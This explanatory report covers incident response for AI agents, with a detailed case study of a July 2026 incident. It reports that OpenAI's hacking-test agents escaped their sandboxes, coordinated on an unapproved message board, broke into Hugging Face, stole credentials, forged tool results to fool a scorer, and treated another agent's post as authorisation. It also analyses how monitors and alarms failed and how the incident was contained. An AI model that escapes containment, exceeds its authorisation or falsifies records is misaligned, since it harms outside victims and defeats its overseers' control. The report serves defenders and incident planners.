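Suppose a needless stop costs the purchasing firm £50 in delayed work. With the monitor in the earlier example, where about one alarm in 1,100 is real, stopping the agent at every alarm saves money only if a real alarm prevents a loss of more than about £55,000. If a second monitor checked the first and their mistakes were independent, eight real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and the break-even loss would fall to £625. Automatic shutdown to prevent a £3,800 fraud would then save money, whereas with one monitor it would cost more than it saved.

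The calculation also changes if the automatic response is smaller. Holding the agent's payments for an hour while it continues to collect quotes might cost £2 instead of £50, so the firm could tolerate 25 times as many false alarms for each real one. As with spending cut-offs, an outsider might cause a stoppage on purpose, here by sending text that looks like an attack.

The FBI recommends deciding in advance which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting for approval, and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service. It suggests testing protections on one important service and then repeating an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, to confirm that the service still works. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise operators to write a policy of responses to defined scenarios and build software to enforce it automatically. *Federal agencies recommend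 cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the three agencies also want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. Executives are better placed to decide on the restart than on the first stop, because waiting for an executive before stopping would lose most of the benefit of automation.

### Agents with different owners

The purchasing firm can stop its own agent but cannot correct the notes of the sister company's agent. A supplier can close the agent's account on its portal and refuse its messages. The model company can reject calls made with the firm's key, which prevents the agent from choosing new actions but does not end programs it has already started. A cloud company can suspend the machine, and a bank may be able to freeze a payment. Usually only the operator can work out everything the agent touched, so the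 others depend on it to tell them.

In this case, the firm has to tell the sister company that the account number is false, and tell the real supplier that somebody is impersonating it. An email from one agent to the other would be a poor way to correct the account number, because the sister company's agent has no better reason to believe the correction than the original message, and a fraudster could send a false correction too. A telephone call to a number already on file avoids both problems.

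An outside victim may not know whose agent caused the harm. The sister company can see who sent the false account number, but a website broken into by an unknown agent may have only an internet address belonging to a cloud company. The cloud company can identify its customer but may do no more than forward the website's complaint. If the agent signed its requests, the website could identify the company running it, but signing is voluntary. Some victims do not know that anything has happened. TechTarget reports that one of the three incidents in which Claude entered outside systems went undetected for months.

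Organisations can prepare for a breach by someone else's agent. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training provider, includes checking whether an organisation's incident plan covers a vendor's internal test breaching its systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. A victim would probably want the times of the agent's actions, a list of any credentials it obtained, and confirmation that the operator has stopped it.

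### NIST's guidance and the question of victims

NIST's general incident response guide long predates AI agents. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traces it from a 1991 forerunner to the 2025 revision. Nelson presented possible changes for AI at a workshop on 14 May attended by more than 400 people. NIST announced the resulting report in a bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Future work includes updating the general guide and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

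The October guidance is more specific, defining an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. Such actions can include unauthorised financial transactions. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Splitting orders to avoid an approval limit might therefore qualify, but a payment caused by a prompt injection would not, and a payment on a fraudster's invoice probably would not either. At 11:05 on Monday, however, the firm would not yet know why its agent had paid, and it would need to take the same first steps whatever the reason.

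The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it says that some practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) went further in a press release on 20 October, strongly encouraging all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices.

In a TechRadar opinion piece published on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argued that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes was very probably criticising the October guidance, which Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, had also presented as advice on rogue agents.

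The guidance offers a partial answer. It advises operators to set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. But all of these steps are voluntary for the operator. A reporting channel is also little help to a victim who has only a cloud company's internet address and does not yet know which operator to contact.

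## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The company reported the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents got online by exploiting flaws in OpenAI's package store, then broke into Hugging Face to get help with the test.

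OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
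|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In training runs, left notes in the store asking one another for missing files | No response that OpenAI reports |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and getting online |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights in the store | An alert reported a port sweep, a search for open network services; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
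| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI revoked credentials, fixed a known flaw, rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Got online again, started a new message board and shared 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials | No response that OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
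| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face, then disclosed it |

The two companies found the link almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because an attacker had stolen them.

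By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They had gone from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They had also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

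The agents did much less damage to customers than that access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. Most of the actions failed. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent had made every destructive cloud request as a simulation.

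Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of starting their main message board. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had said they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

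### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same credential for the package store. The agents needed it to install software, but it also let them write files, and they used it to leave their first notes in May without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents used the credential and a flaw in the store to make themselves administrators.

A separate read-only credential for each workload would probably have prevented the first notes. It might not have prevented the second step, because the flaw turned an ordinary credential into an administrator credential. But it would have let OpenAI trace the request to one workload and cut off only that workload.

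OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. The store accepted some requests without a login, however, and two days later agents were using these to leave notes again.

The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the agents abused a misconfigured internal connector at Hugging Face that used a single shared credential. With a stolen connector credential, one agent could list about 54 of the company's clusters. The 14 credentials the agents had used to get started belonged to Hugging Face users, and somebody had left them in a public dataset.

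### An indirect route to the internet

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package store instead.

Agents had been using the store in this way since late May. After OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, the store rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses, which could easily have looked like proof that the repair had worked. An agent got through at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined.

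The July repair closed a route to administrator rights but left the store connected to both the agents and the internet. Agents then found other flaws in the store, including some nobody had known about. Removing the store's live connection would have protected against flaws OpenAI had not yet found.

Once online, the agents also set up a base outside OpenAI's network. An agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running without a login requirement. The weakness was in the customer's application, not Modal's platform. Hugging Face had to contact Modal to get the agents locked out. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data.

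### An unplanned channel between separate tests

OpenAI intended the agents in these tests to work alone, but the package store let them see traces of one another's activity, and they then began writing to one another. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

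The board let every agent use what the most successful one had found. A single agent found the leaked credentials on 10 July, and the next morning it found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the others.

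Agents also mistook posts on the board for authorisation. In one example from OpenAI's account, an agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its task did not cover an outside company. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the first.

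Some agents read the board, recognised the activity as hacking and declined to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This did not stop the attack, because it needed only some of the agents to continue.

The rebuild on 6 July had wiped the earlier message board as a side effect, but agents started new ones on 8 July. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages there. They also exchanged some files through outside services, so they could still have communicated once they were online even if all writes to the store had been blocked.

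### Alarms read separately

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did. In late May, a team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders to the port-sweep alert found that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the store as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

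When the store failed a week later, responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator control. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, according to OpenAI, even though other responders had identified it eight days earlier. The leaders therefore repaired the server and let the tests that had compromised it restart.

Together, the warnings meant that agents were cooperating without permission, could get online and had taken over shared infrastructure. Viewed separately, the notes might have been a curiosity, the port sweep an expected part of a hacking test, and the outage a fault in one service. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests.

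Hugging Face also had trouble connecting separate warnings. SANS reports that the agents' early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. The company's monitoring eventually detected the intrusion by using a language model to connect these weak signals. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

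Hugging Face's investigators first used commercial models, which refused to analyse the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own computers. The company says this let it do in hours work that usually takes days. SANS recommends having a model of this kind tested and ready before an incident.

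OpenAI's response on 19 July was also slow compared with the speed of the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their container. The first alert showed only unusual account activity, so some delay is understandable, but pausing the tests in the early afternoon could have prevented much of this.

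The agents also tried to falsify the records an investigator would use. Wijk and colleagues found made-up tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The ones they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, and the agents seemed to want to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. These two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs or different logs.

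### The clean-up

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, ended six workloads that agents had started, and disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages. If the responders had searched for a single intruder's account, they would have missed nearly all of this.

Deleting the accounts would not have been enough, because some agents could make new ones. On 13 July, agents stole a key that the store used to sign administrator credentials. They left it, with the code for using it, in a part of the store that anyone on the internal network could read. On 19 July, agents in a different test, running on another internal model, found these files and used them to make themselves administrators. They did not have to find a flaw or keep any earlier program running.

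OpenAI therefore rebuilt the affected cluster along with its database and storage. It also had to preserve and then remove files that agents had placed in an outside company's public storage. Hugging Face rebuilt its own compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

As part of the clean-up, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model and others in its family by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. That version had very little traffic, which may be why the first search missed it.

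### What OpenAI found about the causes

Across many attempts, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. That means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved at least once:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI's models never solved 22% of ExploitGym's tasks, though some of these may be solvable. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think a larger share, 30–40% of the target programs, cannot be broken in the intended way. Either this estimate is too high or models solved some of those tasks in unintended ways.

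Participation in the message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of text that OpenAI let an agent generate while working on a task. Some agents had far larger allowances than OpenAI's customers can buy. OpenAI concludes that persistence made the misbehaviour worse. That is plausible, but the figures do not separate greater willingness to cheat from greater opportunity, because an agent that works for longer has more time to find the board, and one with an easy task may finish before finding it.

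Training had probably encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high score. OpenAI's review found that agents probed their surroundings this way more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. The company had also trained its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to unapproved channels.

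OpenAI says the missing safeguards also contributed to the incident. In preliminary experiments afterward, the harness and standing instructions from its public products reduced agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. A model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested it on.

### What OpenAI changed

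OpenAI made some changes within days and announced others in August, when several were still in progress.

| What failed | First response | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the agents' code | Required small virtual machines for this kind of research | Virtual-machine sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted model code |
| Limits on internet access | Blocked outbound traffic and removed the package store | Separate network controls around the sandbox and the cluster |
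| Monitoring | Blocked ExploitGym from running | Monitors that read the models' reasoning in all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response to alarms | Brought in staff from across the company | Alerts day and night, rules for escalation, and clearer authority to stop or restart a run |
| The models' behaviour | Shut down the research model | Training to report broken tasks, stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions |

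The independent network layers address the most direct cause. OpenAI is also adding decoys that should raise an alarm when an agent accesses them. SANS recommends decoys too, because agents cannot easily tell a fake credential from a real one.

For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning, so in the worst case an agent might have about an hour before the pause. The company is working on a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

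The rule changes what happens when staff are unsure, but on 27 June they had little doubt, because they had correctly traced the port sweep to a hacking test. The 30-minute limit will not help if a responder treats unexpected behaviour by an approved test as a false alarm. The response in such cases therefore depends largely on the new escalation rules, which are supposed to define attempts to cross a boundary or coordinate between runs as reasons to act.

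OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have come by early on 10 July. That would have left time to stop the tests before the attack.

OpenAI made this estimate retrospectively, after using what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. A monitor tuned to find known behaviour in old records will usually do better on those records than on an unfamiliar case. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same settings would have produced. The estimate also covers only the alert, not how staff would have responded to it. OpenAI's staff had already received an alert on 27 June and did not stop the run.

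### What critics say is missing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned them that other methods would fail, but they do not quote the instructions in full. Readers cannot check, then, whether OpenAI also told the agents to stay off the internet or leave other companies' systems alone. Whether agents had such instructions mattered in the incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute.

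Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which includes code and evidence from its systems. The good reasons for not publishing working attacks do not apply to OpenAI's internal decisions. The company describes the 27 June advice not to stop the run in one sentence, without explaining the reasoning behind it. A team saw the message board in May, but OpenAI does not say whom that team told about it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

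The independent investigation did not fill these gaps. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though Wijk and colleagues say no redaction affected their conclusions except where they note it. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the method would fail badly in a more serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back for more data.

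Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They reported that these agents made errors and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too favourably. They found no sign that the agents had deliberately deceived them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

Others wanted more than a fuller report. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence. Schneier asked why the authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. One of his readers replied that prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the case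 looked more like recklessness. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### How far the case applies to ordinary deployments

The incident does not show how often an ordinary business agent, such as one that handles purchasing, would break into another company, because these agents ran under very different conditions. OpenAI told them to hack, turned off the filters that would have stopped them, gave some of them very large allowances and launched tens of thousands at once. Many had tasks they probably could not complete. Most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release.

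OpenAI's normal safeguards reduced this behaviour a hundredfold, which is a good reason to expect much less of it from the company's public products. But OpenAI gives only the ratio, and the number of agents that would still behave this way depends on the starting rate and the total number of agents. If 5% of agents would attack infrastructure without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 2,000, or about ten in a group of 20,000. Even a few could still matter, because in July one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in.

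Some of the early behaviour arose during more ordinary work. The agent that first tried to break out through the store in May was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the files linked in it. The agent that left the first request for help needed a missing protein database. Neither had a hacking task, though both were in training and lacked the safeguards of a public product. A purchasing agent will also encounter dead links and requests it cannot fulfil, so its instructions should explicitly allow it to stop and report the problem.

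Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The later stages of the attack support that view, because the agents kept finding previously unknown flaws. The earlier stages required less skill. Any firm could let several agents share a login or connect them to a server that can reach the internet, and its staff could fail to tell one another about a strange alert. These weaknesses do not depend on which model the firm uses or whether its safeguards are on.
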